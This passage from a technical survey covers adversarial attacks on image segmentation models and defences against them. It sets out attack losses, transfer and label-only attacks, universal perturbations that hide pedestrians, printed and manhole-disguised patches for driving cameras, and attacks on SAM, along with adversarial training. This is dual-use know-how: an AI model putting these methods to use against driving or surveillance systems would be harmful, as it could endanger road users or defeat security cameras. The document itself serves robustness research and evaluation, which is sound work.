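which shrinks to zero as $p_y$ does. Confidently wrong pixels drop out by themselves, without a mask and without a jump.

### A loss with an adjustable peak

With each of these losses, the attacker has to accept whatever balance between confident and doubtful pixels the formula happens to give. The attack that Matyasko and colleagues published in May 2026, TsallisPGD, makes the balance adjustable. It uses the Tsallis cross-entropy

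$$L_q(p_y)=\frac{1-p_y^{\,1-q}}{1-q}$$

for $q<1$. As $q$ approaches 1, this turns into ordinary cross-entropy. At $q=0$ it is simply $1-p_y$, so the attacker minimises the average probability of the true class. Differentiating gives $-p_y^{-q}$, and the derivative of $-\log p_y$ is $-1/p_y$, so

$$\frac{\partial L_q}{\partial p_y}=p_y^{\,1-q}\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{CE}}}{\partial p_y}$$

The Tsallis loss therefore multiplies each pixel's cross-entropy gradient by $p_y^{1-q}$. Together with the earlier bound, this makes a pixel's total weight roughly $p_y^{1-q}(1-p_y)$. The first factor removes confidently wrong pixels. The second removes those that are so confidently right that a small push hardly affects them. To find the peak, take the logarithm and set its derivative to zero:

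$$\frac{1-q}{p}-\frac{1}{1-p}=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p^\star=\frac{1-q}{2-q}$$

The lower bound on the gradient's length peaks at 0.5 for $q=0$ and at 0.75 for $q=-2$, and the location of the peak tends to 0 as $q$ approaches 1. The tighter upper bound peaks at the same place.

For the two example pixels, the losses give these weights:

| Loss | Multiplier on the cross-entropy gradient | Wrong pixel, $p_y=0.02$ | Right pixel, $p_y=0.9$ |
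|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| SegPGD, first step | 0 if wrong, 1 if right | 0 | 0.10 |
| SegPGD, last step | about ½ | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0 if wrong, 1 if right | 0 | 0.10 |
| CosPGD | $p_y/\lVert\mathbf{p}\rVert_2$ | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Jensen–Shannon | $\tfrac12 p_y\log(1+1/p_y)$ | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Tsallis, $q=0$ | $p_y$ | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Tsallis, $q=-2$ | $p_y^3$ | 0.00001 | 0.07 |

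Only the relative weights within a row matter, because multiplying the whole gradient by a constant doesn't change its sign. In the CosPGD row, the cosine is a fixed multiplier and all the remaining probability is on one other class. CosPGD and Tsallis with $q=0$ give nearly the same result. Jensen–Shannon weights the two pixels about equally, which fits Croce and colleagues' tests, where it did better than the mask at small budgets and worse at large ones.

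A correctly classified pixel with $p_y=0.999$ has a weight of about 0.001 under cross-entropy, and no multiplier in the table raises it. Such pixels can gain influence only when the weights of other pixels fall.

Matyasko and colleagues tried six fixed values of $q$ and found no single best one. On robust models for PASCAL VOC and ADE20K, the value that lowered pixel accuracy most was 0.5 at a budget of 4/255, 0 at 8/255 and −1 at 12/255. A stronger focus on confident pixels therefore worked better at larger budgets, which is consistent with Croce and colleagues' conjecture. The pattern didn't hold on Cityscapes, where the budgets were all 1/255 or less. There, −2 was best at the smallest budget and −1 at the two larger ones.

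TsallisPGD therefore changes $q$ during the attack, from −2 at the first step to 1 at the last, which moves the peak from 0.75 down to 0. Matyasko and colleagues picked this range from six candidates on separate validation images and used it throughout. Like SegPGD, TsallisPGD starts by focusing on correctly classified pixels and ends with plain cross-entropy.

### The Segmentation Ensemble Attack

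The best loss depends on the model and the budget, so Croce and colleagues combine three losses in their Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA). Two, the Jensen–Shannon loss and the masked cross-entropy, target pixel accuracy, and the third targets mIoU.

An attacker can't optimise mIoU one image at a time, because evaluators usually add up each class's pixels over the whole test set before dividing. Croce and colleagues replace it with an upper bound that does split into images. For class $s$, let $TP_s$ be the number of pixels of that class that the model gets right, $FN_s$ the number it misses, $FP_s$ the number it wrongly assigns to the class, and $N_s=TP_s+FN_s$ the number that truly belong to it. Then

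$$\text{mIoU}=\frac1K\sum_{s=1}^{K}\frac{TP_s}{TP_s+FP_s+FN_s}\;\le\;\frac1K\sum_{s=1}^{K}\frac{TP_s}{N_s}$$

since leaving $FP_s$ out of the denominator can only raise the fraction. On the right-hand side, every right pixel of class $s$ contributes $1/N_s$, whichever image it is in. The third loss is the masked cross-entropy with this weight:

$$L_{\text{MCE-Bal}}=\frac{1}{N_y}\,\mathbb{1}\big[\arg\max_k u_k=y\big]\cdot(-\log p_y)$$

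Croce and colleagues count the class pixels in the training set, so that the attack uses no information from the test set. In the earlier example with eight road pixels and two pedestrian pixels, flipping a pedestrian pixel lowers the bound four times as much as flipping a road pixel. The bound can be loose because it ignores false alarms. When the model in that example mislabelled two road pixels as pedestrian, the mIoU was 62.5% but the bound was 87.5%. The mIoU is always zero when the bound is zero.

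SEA runs APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size based on the loss's progress, once for 300 steps on each of the three losses. The masked losses drop a pixel from the sum when its prediction flips, so they can fall as the attack succeeds. Croce and colleagues therefore apply the mask only when they compute the gradient, and use the unmasked loss to track APGD's progress.

Croce and colleagues start their attack with a larger budget than the one allowed, then shrink it in stages. They had noticed that attacks sometimes got stuck whichever loss they used, although a larger budget eventually brought accuracy down to zero. They spend the first 30% of the steps at twice the true budget, the next 30% at one and a half times, and the last 40% at the true budget. For a 300-step attack with a budget of 12/255, that is 90 steps at 24/255, 90 at 18/255 and 120 at 12/255. Each time the budget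 shrinks, they clip the perturbation to the new limit and continue from there, so the final image stays within the true budget. In almost every case, this beat both a single 300-step run at the true budget and three shorter runs from random starting points with the same total number of steps.

SEA then has three attacked versions of every test image and must choose among them. For pixel accuracy, it takes the version with the lowest accuracy for each image. For mIoU, the choices depend on each other. If one attack makes the model label a stretch of road as bus, the damage to the bus score depends on how many bus pixels the model gets right in all the other images. PASCAL VOC has 1,449 validation images, which allow $3^{1449}$ combinations, so Croce and colleagues use a greedy search:

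1. Start with the single attack that gives the lowest mIoU over the whole test set, and use it for every image.
2. Go through the images in random order. For each one, switch to another attack if that lowers the overall mIoU.
3. Repeat until a full round brings no improvement, which usually takes 5 to 10 rounds.

The search uses only the pixel counts for each image and attack, so it takes very little computation. It can stop at a combination that no single switch improves, even if a better combination exists.

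### One robust model under every attack

Both Croce and colleagues and Matyasko and colleagues attacked the same robust PASCAL VOC model, a UPerNet segmentation network built on the ConvNeXt-T image classifier. On clean images, its pixel accuracy is 92.7% and its mIoU about 75%. At a budget of 12/255, they measured:

| Attack | Pixel accuracy, Croce and colleagues | mIoU | Pixel accuracy, Matyasko and colleagues | mIoU |
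|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | – | – | 53.1% | 23.2% |
| CosPGD | 56.6% | 26.4% | 34.6% | 12.6% |
| SegPGD | 45.3% | 15.8% | 35.9% | 11.6% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 38.6% | 15.1% | 38.4% | 15.2% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 31.5% | 10.3% | 31.5% | 10.1% |
| Balanced masked cross-entropy | 36.9% | 6.7% | – | – |
| TsallisPGD | – | – | 30.7% | 9.7% |
| SEA, worst of three | 28.1% | 5.5% | – | – |

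Croce and colleagues measured pixel accuracy of 56.6% under CosPGD and 28.1% under SEA, so the model looked twice as robust under the older attack. This comparison mixes the effects of the loss and the optimiser, because they ran their own losses with APGD and the shrinking range, but ran CosPGD and SegPGD as ordinary PGD with a fixed step size. When Matyasko and colleagues ran every loss under the same setup, the Jensen–Shannon and masked results hardly changed, but SegPGD improved by 9 points and CosPGD by 22.

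The optimiser may not explain all of CosPGD's improvement. Croce and colleagues had no code for the attack, so they wrote their own. They describe computing the cosine after a sigmoid, which squashes each score separately, whereas Agnihotri and colleagues use a softmax. This difference could matter a lot. Suppose a misclassified pixel scores 2 for its true class, 6 for the predicted class and far below zero for all the others. With a softmax its weight is about 0.02, so the pixel barely affects the attack, but with sigmoids its weight is 0.66.

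When every loss uses the same optimiser, plain cross-entropy is still clearly the worst, leaving pixel accuracy at 53.1% against 30.7% for TsallisPGD. The improved losses differ much less, and TsallisPGD beats the mask by less than a point. Across 21 combinations of model, dataset and budget, TsallisPGD had the best average rank for pixel accuracy, 1.38 out of 6, but the mask beat it in several. SEA's lower figure comes from three runs of 300 steps, while TsallisPGD's comes from one. When Matyasko and colleagues combined several fixed values of $q$ in the same way, pixel accuracy fell to 27.2%, slightly below SEA's, but the mIoU of 7.3% was slightly above SEA's.

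The difference between attacks also depends on the perturbation budget. Croce and colleagues had trained this model against perturbations of 4/255. At that budget, every attack in both papers left its pixel accuracy between 88.6% and 90.4%, and plain cross-entropy was only 0.3 points behind TsallisPGD. The gap grew to 4 points at 8/255 and 22 points at 12/255. When few pixels are misclassified, cross-entropy wastes little of its gradient on them. An evaluator who stays within the training budget may therefore not notice that the attack is weak.

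In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) ran ten attacks on every image at 8/255 and kept the worst result for the model. Four of the ten came from an earlier version of SEA. No single attack was best in every test. In one Cityscapes test, on a DeepLabV3 model trained entirely on images attacked with SegPGD, the best single attack used plain cross-entropy with the Adam optimiser, which adapts the step size for each pixel value. It reduced the mIoU, averaged over images, to 23.1%, compared with 25.1% for the best of the four SEA attacks and 21.8% for all ten attacks together. A better optimiser can evidently make up for a poor loss, at least on some models.

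On the UPerNet model, the ten attacks left an mIoU of 32.8% at 8/255, against the 34.6% that Croce and colleagues had measured with SEA. The two groups resized the images differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that SEA came fairly close to the strength of the larger set. When Halmosi and colleagues computed mIoU for each image separately and averaged the results, the same model under the same attacks scored 13.2%, down from 74.1% on clean images. Pooled mIoU gives large objects more weight, which had hidden the loss of small ones. In their examples, the attacks erased small birds completely, while much of a large bird survived. SEA's balanced loss doesn't address this, since it weights a pixel by how common its class is in the training set, not by the size of the object. An attacker who wanted to erase small objects could divide each pixel's loss by the number of pixels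 its class has in that image.

### What a gradient attack can't check

All of these attacks weight the gradients of the individual pixels, so no choice of weights will help if those gradients carry no useful information. Gradients become uninformative when a defence masks them, for example by adding a step that the attacker can't differentiate or by making the model so confident that its gradients almost vanish. The model then looks robust although damaging perturbations exist. Arnab and colleagues' overconfident CRF network was a mild case.

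AutoAttack, a widely used test suite for image classifiers, includes a black-box attack for this reason, but SEA does not. Croce and colleagues left adding one to future work and warn that SEA may overestimate the robustness of defences that mask gradients. They argue that adversarial training rarely causes masking, and results on their own models offer some support for this. If masking were hiding weaknesses, perturbations computed on a different model might do more damage than SEA. On a robust ADE20K model at 8/255, they did much less damage. Pixel accuracy was 68.6% with perturbations from a standard model and 63.1% with perturbations from a less robust one, against 33.3% under SEA. This is reassuring for that model, but it isn't evidence about other types of defence, such as those that clean up the image before passing it to the model.

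Perturbations computed on one network can transfer to another. Agnihotri and colleagues used CosPGD to compute perturbations on DeepLabV3, which lowered PSPNet's mIoU on PASCAL VOC from 76.8% to 1.2%. The conditions favoured transfer because both networks were standard models built on the same type of classifier, ResNet-50. *FSPGD* (2025) describes an attack designed for transfer, which compares features from a network's middle layers instead of its final class scores.

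The attacker can also query the target model and use only the labels it returns. Chen, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into Decision-based Black-box Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, explain why methods from image classification don't carry over to segmentation. An attacker can start with a large perturbation that fools a classifier, then shrink it as long as the label stays wrong. With a segmentation model, mIoU rises again as the perturbation shrinks, so there is no clear point at which to stop. Successive random changes also undo each other, because pixels misclassified after one change return to their true class after the next.

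Their Discrete Linear Attack starts from the clean image instead. It spends the first fifth of its queries on random patterns of horizontal or vertical stripes that move every value up or down by the full perturbation budget, and keeps the pattern that gives the lowest mIoU. It then reverses the sign of the whole pattern, followed by smaller and smaller blocks of it, and keeps each reversal that lowers the mIoU further. With 50 queries and a perturbation budget of 8/255, it cut PSPNet's mIoU on Cityscapes from 77.8% to 2.1%.

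For comparison, Matyasko and colleagues' gradient attacks reduced a standard PSPNet's score on Cityscapes to 0.1% with a budget of 0.5/255, a sixteenth as large. The stripes were also less effective against other models. SegFormer kept 18.1% on Cityscapes and 28.9% on ADE20K, about two thirds of its clean ADE20K score. Chen and colleagues tested only models with ordinary training. An attack that leaves an undefended SegFormer with two thirds of its score could easily miss a defended model's weaknesses, so its failure to break such a model would be weak evidence that the model's gradients are sound. *SegPAR* (2026) extends label-only attacks to perturbations that change only a few pixels, and notes that such attacks on segmentation have received little attention.

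## Patches, universal perturbations and attacks on promptable segmentation

Most of the attacks in the previous section compute a new perturbation for every image and may change every pixel. Someone who wants to fool the cameras of passing cars can do neither, because they don't know what the cameras will capture and can only alter objects in the street. Some researchers have therefore studied attackers who compute one pattern in advance, or who may change only part of the image. Others have studied attackers who don't have the target model.

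### One pattern for every image

A universal perturbation is a pattern that an attacker computes once and then adds to any image. Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, used one with a budget of 10/255 to make a segmentation model miss pedestrians. They had white-box access to the model, a fully convolutional network trained on Cityscapes, but computed the pattern without access to the test images.

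The attacker needs a target label map for each training image. Metzen and colleagues took the model's own prediction, deleted the pedestrian pixels and gave each of them the label of the nearest remaining pixel, so that a person in front of a wall became wall. They then ran a version of PGD that averages the gradient over all $m$ training images:

$$\Xi^{t+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_\epsilon\Big\{\Xi^{t}-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_x L^{\omega}\big(f(x_k+\Xi^{t}),\,y_k^{\text{target}}\big)\Big)\Big\}$$

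Here $f$ is the model and $\Xi$ is the pattern. The minus sign is there because the attacker minimizes the loss on the target map rather than maximizing the loss on the true one. The loss $L^\omega$ gives pedestrian pixels the weight $\omega$ and all other pixels $1-\omega$. Pedestrians fill so little of a street scene that, with equal weights, the attack kept 96% of background pixels but hid only 41% of pedestrian pixels. With $\omega=0.9999$, it kept 86% of background pixels and hid 92% of pedestrian pixels.

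A pattern with a free value for every pixel can also overfit. On the training images, the attack hid practically all pedestrian pixels. To help the pattern generalise, Metzen and colleagues optimised a tile of 512 by 512 pixels and repeated it across the image. On new images, a budget of 5/255 hid 81% of pedestrian pixels, but 2/255 hid only 34%. The 10/255 pattern hid 84.5% on CamVid, another street-scene dataset, without being recomputed.

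The attack changes the labels of 14% of the background, and Metzen and colleagues concede that the patchy label maps would probably make a careful observer suspicious. They also built a pattern designed to make the model output the same street scene whatever the input, and 91% of pixels in new images took the intended label. Burglars could use a similar pattern to make a fixed surveillance camera's output show an empty shop. Both attacks require the attacker to edit the digital image, because the pattern covers all of it.

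### Changing one region to relabel another

Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, restricted where the attacker may make changes. They use two masks. $M$ is 1 where the attacker may change the image, and $F$ is 1 where the labels should change. The attacker solves

$$\min_\delta\;\sum_{j:F_j=1}L\big(f(x+M\odot\delta)_j,\,y_j^{\text{target}}\big)+\sum_{j:F_j=0}L\big(f(x+M\odot\delta)_j,\,y_j^{\text{pred}}\big)$$

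where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel and $y^{\text{pred}}$ is the model's prediction on the clean image. The second sum keeps the other labels in place. An attack is indirect when the masks don't overlap, so that the attacker never touches the object whose label changes.

Nakka and Salzmann attacked five Cityscapes networks with white-box access. They changed only static parts of the scene, such as road and buildings, and tried to make the networks label vehicles and people as the nearest background class. With perturbations limited to about 2.5/255, the attack gave 86% of the targeted pixels the intended label on PSPNet and on PSANet, but only 29% on a plain fully convolutional network (FCN). PSPNet pools features over large parts of the image, and PSANet connects every position to every other. This context helps them recognise objects, but it also lets a change in one place affect labels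 far away.

They conclude that more accurate networks are more sensitive to indirect attacks, but their results suggest that a network's use of context matters more than its accuracy. The attack relabelled 80% of the targeted pixels on DANet, which also uses attention across the whole image, even though DANet's clean mIoU was almost the same as the FCN's (67% against 66%).

The difference remains when the attacker has to keep away from the targets. The table gives the share of targeted pixels that took the intended label when every changed pixel was at least a certain distance from any vehicle or person, in images of 1,024 by 512 pixels:

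| Network | 50 pixels | 100 pixels | 150 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| DRN | 22% | 3% | 1% |
| DANet | 81% | 43% | 10% |
| PSPNet | 73% | 60% | 23% |
| PSANet | 71% | 65% | 47% |

These attacks needed much larger changes. The budget allowed changes of up to half the full range of pixel values, and on PSPNet the perturbations used about 0.3 of the range, or more than 70/255. Noise of this size is plainly visible.

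Nakka and Salzmann looked for the best places for such stickers by dividing the static area into blocks and adding a penalty, $\lambda\sum_t\|M_t\odot\delta\|_2$, where $M_t$ selects block $t$. The penalty drives the perturbation to exactly zero in blocks that contribute little. Perturbing only the most effective 5% of the static area still relabelled 44% of the targeted pixels on PSANet, but only 1% on the FCN. They also used 100 photographs to learn a universal patch covering 2.3% of the image, placed at its centre. In new photographs, the patch changed 60% of all labels on PSANet, 11% on PSPNet and 4% on the FCN.

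Newer transformer models rely even more on attention across the whole image. In *Benchmarking the spatial robustness of DNNs via natural and adversarial localized corruptions* (2025), Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues compared 14 driving models using white-box attacks at 16/255 and 32/255 inside a limited region. Transformers coped well with natural corruption in part of the image but were highly vulnerable to adversarial noise there, while convolutional models showed the opposite pattern. A single attack understated the vulnerability, because attacking the same region again and targeting only the pixels that were still correctly labelled flipped more labels. The combined score therefore shows which pixels an attacker can flip, though no single perturbation necessarily flips them all.

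### Printed patches, in simulation and outdoors

A printed patch has to work from different distances and angles and in different light. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that noise computed for one image fails under such changes. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimises the patch for its average effect over many random variations:

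$$\delta^\star=\arg\max_\delta\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\zeta,\eta}\Big[L\big(f(g(x,\zeta(\delta),\eta)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\zeta$ changes the patch's appearance, for example its brightness, $\eta$ sets its position and size, and $g$ pastes it into image $x$. *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, 2022) used this method with white-box access and no limit on the pixel values inside the patch. Extra loss terms favour smooth patches and printable colours. The attack loss excludes the pixels under the patch, so the patch has to cause segmentation errors in the rest of the scene.

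They began by pasting patches into Cityscapes photographs. Any patch lowers the score by hiding part of the scene, so the fair baseline is a random one. With patches covering almost 9% of the image, they measured these mIoU scores:

| Model | Random patch | EOT patch | Patch optimised for one fixed position |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 60% | 38% | 28% |
| BiSeNet | 54% | 19% | 5% |
| DDRNet | 65% | 45% | 9% |
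| PSPNet | 67% | 1% | 0% |

The ranking of the attacks reversed in CARLA, a driving simulator, where the patches were on billboards 7.5 metres wide at three locations. The fixed-position patches, which had been the strongest on photographs, lowered mIoU by at most two points more than a random patch. The strongest attack in CARLA used the exact positions of the camera and billboard to warp the patch correctly in each training view. It cut BiSeNet's mIoU from 44% to 31% at one location and DDRNet's from 62% to 49% at another. In the other seven combinations of model and location, it lowered mIoU by only 2 to 6 points.

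For the outdoor test, Nesti and colleagues took 1,000 photographs from a car in their city, optimised an EOT patch against ICNet on them, and printed it as a one-by-two-metre poster. Unlike a random poster, it changed the labels over a sizeable area around it, but distant parts of the scene kept their labels. The effect also weakened as the poster got further from the camera. They conclude that such attacks have questionable practical relevance for driving.

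However, their outdoor trial was not a hard test. The poster was a fourteenth the area of the simulated billboards, and they could not yet run outdoors the attack that uses exact geometry. They also used ICNet, which they had found to be the most robust of their models on Cityscapes. The follow-up by Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022), *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models*, gives better evidence that patches have a limited reach. The effects of both digital and physical patches often stayed close to the patch.

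The attack is easier if the attacker can put the patch on the target itself. In *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-based Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022), a patch optimised in simulation and then printed made a model label a real cylinder as a cube, though the scene contained only a few simple shapes. *Adversarial Manhole* (2024) disguises patches as manhole covers, which would attract less attention than a billboard of coloured noise. It reports success in a driving simulation and calls for certified defences against patches.

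### Why attacks transfer poorly, and what SegTrans changes

An attacker without access to the target model can compute the perturbation on another model, called a surrogate, but the evidence on how well this works for segmentation is mixed. Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018) found in *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation* that their attacks barely transferred between models. When Metzen and colleagues applied their fixed-scene pattern to PSPNet, the IoU between the model's output and the true labels fell from 75.8% to 8.8%. The output's IoU with the intended scene was only 9.5%, so the pattern severely disrupted the segmentation but mostly failed to produce the scene the attacker wanted.

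*SegTrans* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why attacks transfer poorly between segmentation models. First, a model can use an object's surroundings to correct its label, so a rider may help it recognise a motorcycle whose own features the attack has damaged. Second, different networks rely on different parts of the same object, so a perturbation tuned to the parts the surrogate model uses may miss those that matter to the target model.

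The claim about surroundings seems to contradict Nakka and Salzmann, who found that context makes networks easier to attack. The findings probably differ because the attackers have different access to the target. A white-box attacker can calculate how to use the surroundings against an object, while an attacker with only a surrogate doesn't know how the target uses them. Song and colleagues support their explanation by showing that their attack did more damage when they removed the background from the images.

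Their method, published in October 2025, hides most of the image from the surrogate while it computes the perturbation. It divides the image into 16 cells, keeps a randomly placed square of 32 by 32 pixels in each, and blacks out the rest. At each attack step, it makes $T=5$ such copies with different masks $m_j$ and raises the sum of their losses:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\sum_{j=1}^{T}L_{\text{CE}}\big(f_{\text{surrogate}}((x+\delta)\odot m_j),\,y\big)$$

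Because the surrogate model receives only fragments, the perturbation can't depend on one arrangement of objects or on just a few features. The attacker has no access to the target model or its training data, and the perturbation budget is 8/255.

Song and colleagues report a "success rate" that is really the fall in mIoU in percentage points. Subtracting it from the clean score gives what is left of the target's performance. These are the results on PASCAL VOC when the surrogate was an FCN with different backbones, the image classifiers on which segmentation networks are built:

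| Surrogate's backbone | Target: PSPNet on ResNet-50 | Target: DeepLabV3+ on ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 71.5% | 75.6% |
| MobileNet | 28.4% | 40.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 1.7% | 13.0% |
| ResNet-101 | 9.0% | 2.1% |

The table shows that the surrogate's backbone matters, although Song and colleagues write that the choice of surrogate has little effect. An attacker who guesses the target's backbone correctly does almost as much damage as a white-box attacker. This is consistent with CosPGD's earlier success in transferring attacks between two networks built on ResNet-50. Many segmentation networks use one of a few public backbones, so guessing correctly may not be hard.

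Over 12 pairings of surrogate, target and dataset, SegTrans lowered mIoU by 8.55 points more than EBAD, an attack that combines several surrogates, and ran about twice as fast. But its noise is easier to see. Its average peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of how close two images are, was 30.6 decibels, against about 37.8 for EBAD. These ratios correspond to root-mean-square changes of about 7.6/255 and 3.3/255, so SegTrans changes nearly every pixel by almost the full amount allowed, while EBAD leaves much of that budget unused. The larger changes can't explain all of the gain, because MI-FGSM, an older attack with a change of about 6.3/255, lowered mIoU by almost 10 points less than SegTrans on average.

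### Prompts instead of classes

Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM) has no fixed list of classes. The user clicks a point or draws a box, and the model returns a mask, the set of pixels that belong to the indicated object. SAM 2 extends this to video and uses a memory of earlier frames to follow the object. SAM 3 also accepts a short noun phrase and segments everything that matches it. An attacker can't make these models confuse road with pavement, so they try to ruin the mask instead. They may not know which prompt the user will give.

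Long, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust SAM*, found that attacks computed for a point prompt often fail when the user draws a box. Their own attack targets the image-encoder channels that matter most for both prompts. With white-box access, they set each channel of the encoder's output to zero in turn and record how much the mask changes under each prompt. They keep the channels that rank in the top five for both points and boxes, and optimise the perturbation to push these channels towards negative values.

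They count an attack as successful only if the new mask has an IoU below 0.5 with the original one under both prompts, which favours an attack designed for both. At 16/255, their attack succeeded on 60% to 76% of SAM's images, depending on the dataset, compared with 36% to 45% for an attack computed on boxes and 3% to 11% for one computed on points. Their success rate on SAM 2 was 33% to 37%, and at 4/255 it was at most 20% on either model.

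Their defence changes only 512 of SAM's roughly 94 million parameters. They factor the weights of the encoder's final convolutional layers by singular value decomposition, $W=UPV^{\mathsf T}$, where $U$ and $V$ hold directions and the diagonal matrix $P$ holds the strength of each. They train only $P$, on attacked images with the correct masks. Under the cross-prompt attack, mIoU on PASCAL VOC rose from 6.4% to 35.0%. On clean images with box prompts, mIoU fell from 87.1% to 80.9% on VOC and from 94.0% to 74.0% on SA-1B, the dataset on which Meta trained SAM.

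Tuning raised the model's score on clean VOC images with point prompts from 53.5% to 71.3%. A point on a shirt could mean the shirt or the person, and the tuning may have taught the model which one the VOC labels intend. Part of the gain on attacked images could come from this rather than from resistance to the attack. Long, Xu and colleagues tested the defence on prepared sets of attacked images and didn't report a new attack on the tuned model. An attacker with its weights could run the attack again, so the 35.0% is weak evidence of how well the model would withstand a new attack.

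*Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, September 2026) presents an attack on SAM 3. The attacker has the model's public weights and a perturbation budget of 10/255, and learns one universal pattern from SA-CO, a dataset of images and videos with phrase labels. Before SAM 3 draws a mask, a detector estimates whether the requested object is present. The attack pushes the detector's scores for the whole frame and for individual locations towards a probability of 1%.

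The attack targets phrase, point and box prompts together, and trains on prompts that are hard to attack. For phrases, a language model writes several paraphrases, and the attack trains on the one to which the detector responds most strongly. Boxes get five times the weight of the other prompts in the local part of the loss because they proved harder to defeat. For video, the attack adds a loss term to disrupt the memory that links one frame to the next.

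Under text prompts, the average mIoU of SAM 3 and two variants fell from 70.2% to 4.6% on video and from 78.4% to 4.0% on single images. The results for SAM 3 alone show how much the prompt matters:

| Prompt and dataset | Video, clean | Video, attacked | Single images, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase, SA-CO | 68.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Point, YouTube-VOS | 85.3% | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| Point, MOSE | 69.1% | 8.2% | 0.8% |
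| Point, DAVIS | 69.7% | 7.9% | 0.3% |
| Box, YouTube-VOS | 88.3% | 39.6% | 4.2% |
| Box, MOSE | 75.2% | 25.2% | 8.0% |
| Box, DAVIS | 88.1% | 41.1% | 4.0% |

Boxes resisted the attack much better than points on the same videos, probably because a box gives the model the object's location and size, so less depends on the detector. Most of that advantage disappeared on single images. Phrases are harder to compare with points and boxes because Zhou and colleagues tested phrases only on SA-CO, the dataset from which they had learned the pattern, and tested points and boxes only on other datasets.

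Text prompts were already easy to attack. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an earlier SAM 2 attack on SAM 3, it reduced SAM 3's mIoU to 1.2% on video with text prompts, so the new method's advantage is mainly with points and boxes. Simple image processing didn't help as a defence. Zhou and colleagues tried adding spatter or changing the colour saturation, and the strongest settings cut the score on clean images from about 70% to 40%, while the score on attacked images stayed below 15%.

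## Training segmentation models to resist attack

Simple image processing did little to protect SAM 3, and better accuracy on clean images doesn't protect ordinary segmentation models either. The widest test so far is *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), which covers 76 trained segmentation models on four datasets. It records each model's lowest mIoU under three 20-step attacks (PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD) and, separately, its lowest mIoU under 15 kinds of image corruption, such as noise, blur, snow and fog. Almost all the models failed completely under attacks with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

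Models that handle blur, noise and weather well are not reliably better at resisting attack. The benchmark found a weak positive correlation between the two abilities, and only for attacks that limit the total length of the perturbation, $\|\delta\|_2$, instead of the change to each pixel value. The lack of correlation at a per-pixel limit of 8/255 is weak evidence by itself, because nearly every model scores close to zero there and the scores vary little.

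*Beyond Classification* (2025) found that DINOv2, a general-purpose image model from Meta, withstood blur, JPEG compression and conversion to greyscale, but that plain PGD ruined its performance, including on segmentation. In *Robustness Tokens* (2025), PGD reduced the mIoU of two DINOv2 versions on ADE20K to about 3%. That paper proposes adding learned vectors to the model's input as a defence, but tests this only against an attacker who doesn't know the vectors.

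### Divide-and-conquer training

*Dynamic Divide-and-Conquer Adversarial Training for Robust Semantic Segmentation* (Xu, Zhao and Jia, 2020) was the first thorough attempt at adversarial training for segmentation. In its baseline, half the images in each training batch are attacked and half are left clean to preserve accuracy on normal images. The attack takes three gradient steps with a budget of 0.03, or about 8/255.

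Their main method, DDC-AT, also uses half-clean batches but treats clean pixels differently depending on how sensitive they are. Some clean pixels keep their predicted class when the image is attacked, and others change it. Xu and colleagues argue that it is hard to train the sensitive clean pixels and the attacked pixels together, because the model responds to them so differently. They therefore put three branches on top of a shared backbone:

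- The main branch labels all attacked pixels, plus the clean pixels whose class survives the attack.
- The auxiliary branch labels the clean pixels whose class changes.
- The mask branch predicts which of the other two branches should label each pixel.

If $p$ is 1 for pixels sent to the auxiliary branch and 0 for the rest, the combined output during training is

$$o=p\odot o_{\text{aux}}+(1-p)\odot o_{\text{main}}$$

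The mask branch learns from the attack which pixels change class. As training makes the sensitive pixels more stable, they move to the main branch, until almost none are left in the auxiliary one. The finished model keeps only the main branch, so it runs as fast as an ordinary model.

On PASCAL VOC, a PSPNet trained this way had a clean mIoU of 76.0%, against 76.9% with ordinary training. A six-step attack lowered its mIoU to 33.8%, compared with 27.9% for the half-clean baseline and 5.4% for the ordinary model. When Xu and colleagues increased the attack to 10 and 20 steps, the mIoU changed by no more than 2.5 points, so they concluded that the attack had converged.

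In the DDC-AT paper's own tables, a two-step attack computed on the DDC-AT model left its mIoU at 75.6%, almost the clean score, but two-step perturbations computed on a different network lowered it to 61.5%. This was a warning sign, because a white-box attacker, who has full access to the model, should do at least as well as one without it. When a white-box attack does worse, the model's gradients are probably a poor guide for the attack. The sign was easy to miss because the white-box attack was again the stronger one with four or six steps.

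Better attacks then broke the defence. Croce and colleagues tested it with SEA, which runs three attacks with improved loss functions and keeps the worst result. On PASCAL VOC, pixel accuracy fell from 92.8% on clean images to 0.2% at a perturbation budget of 2/255, a quarter of the budget used in training.

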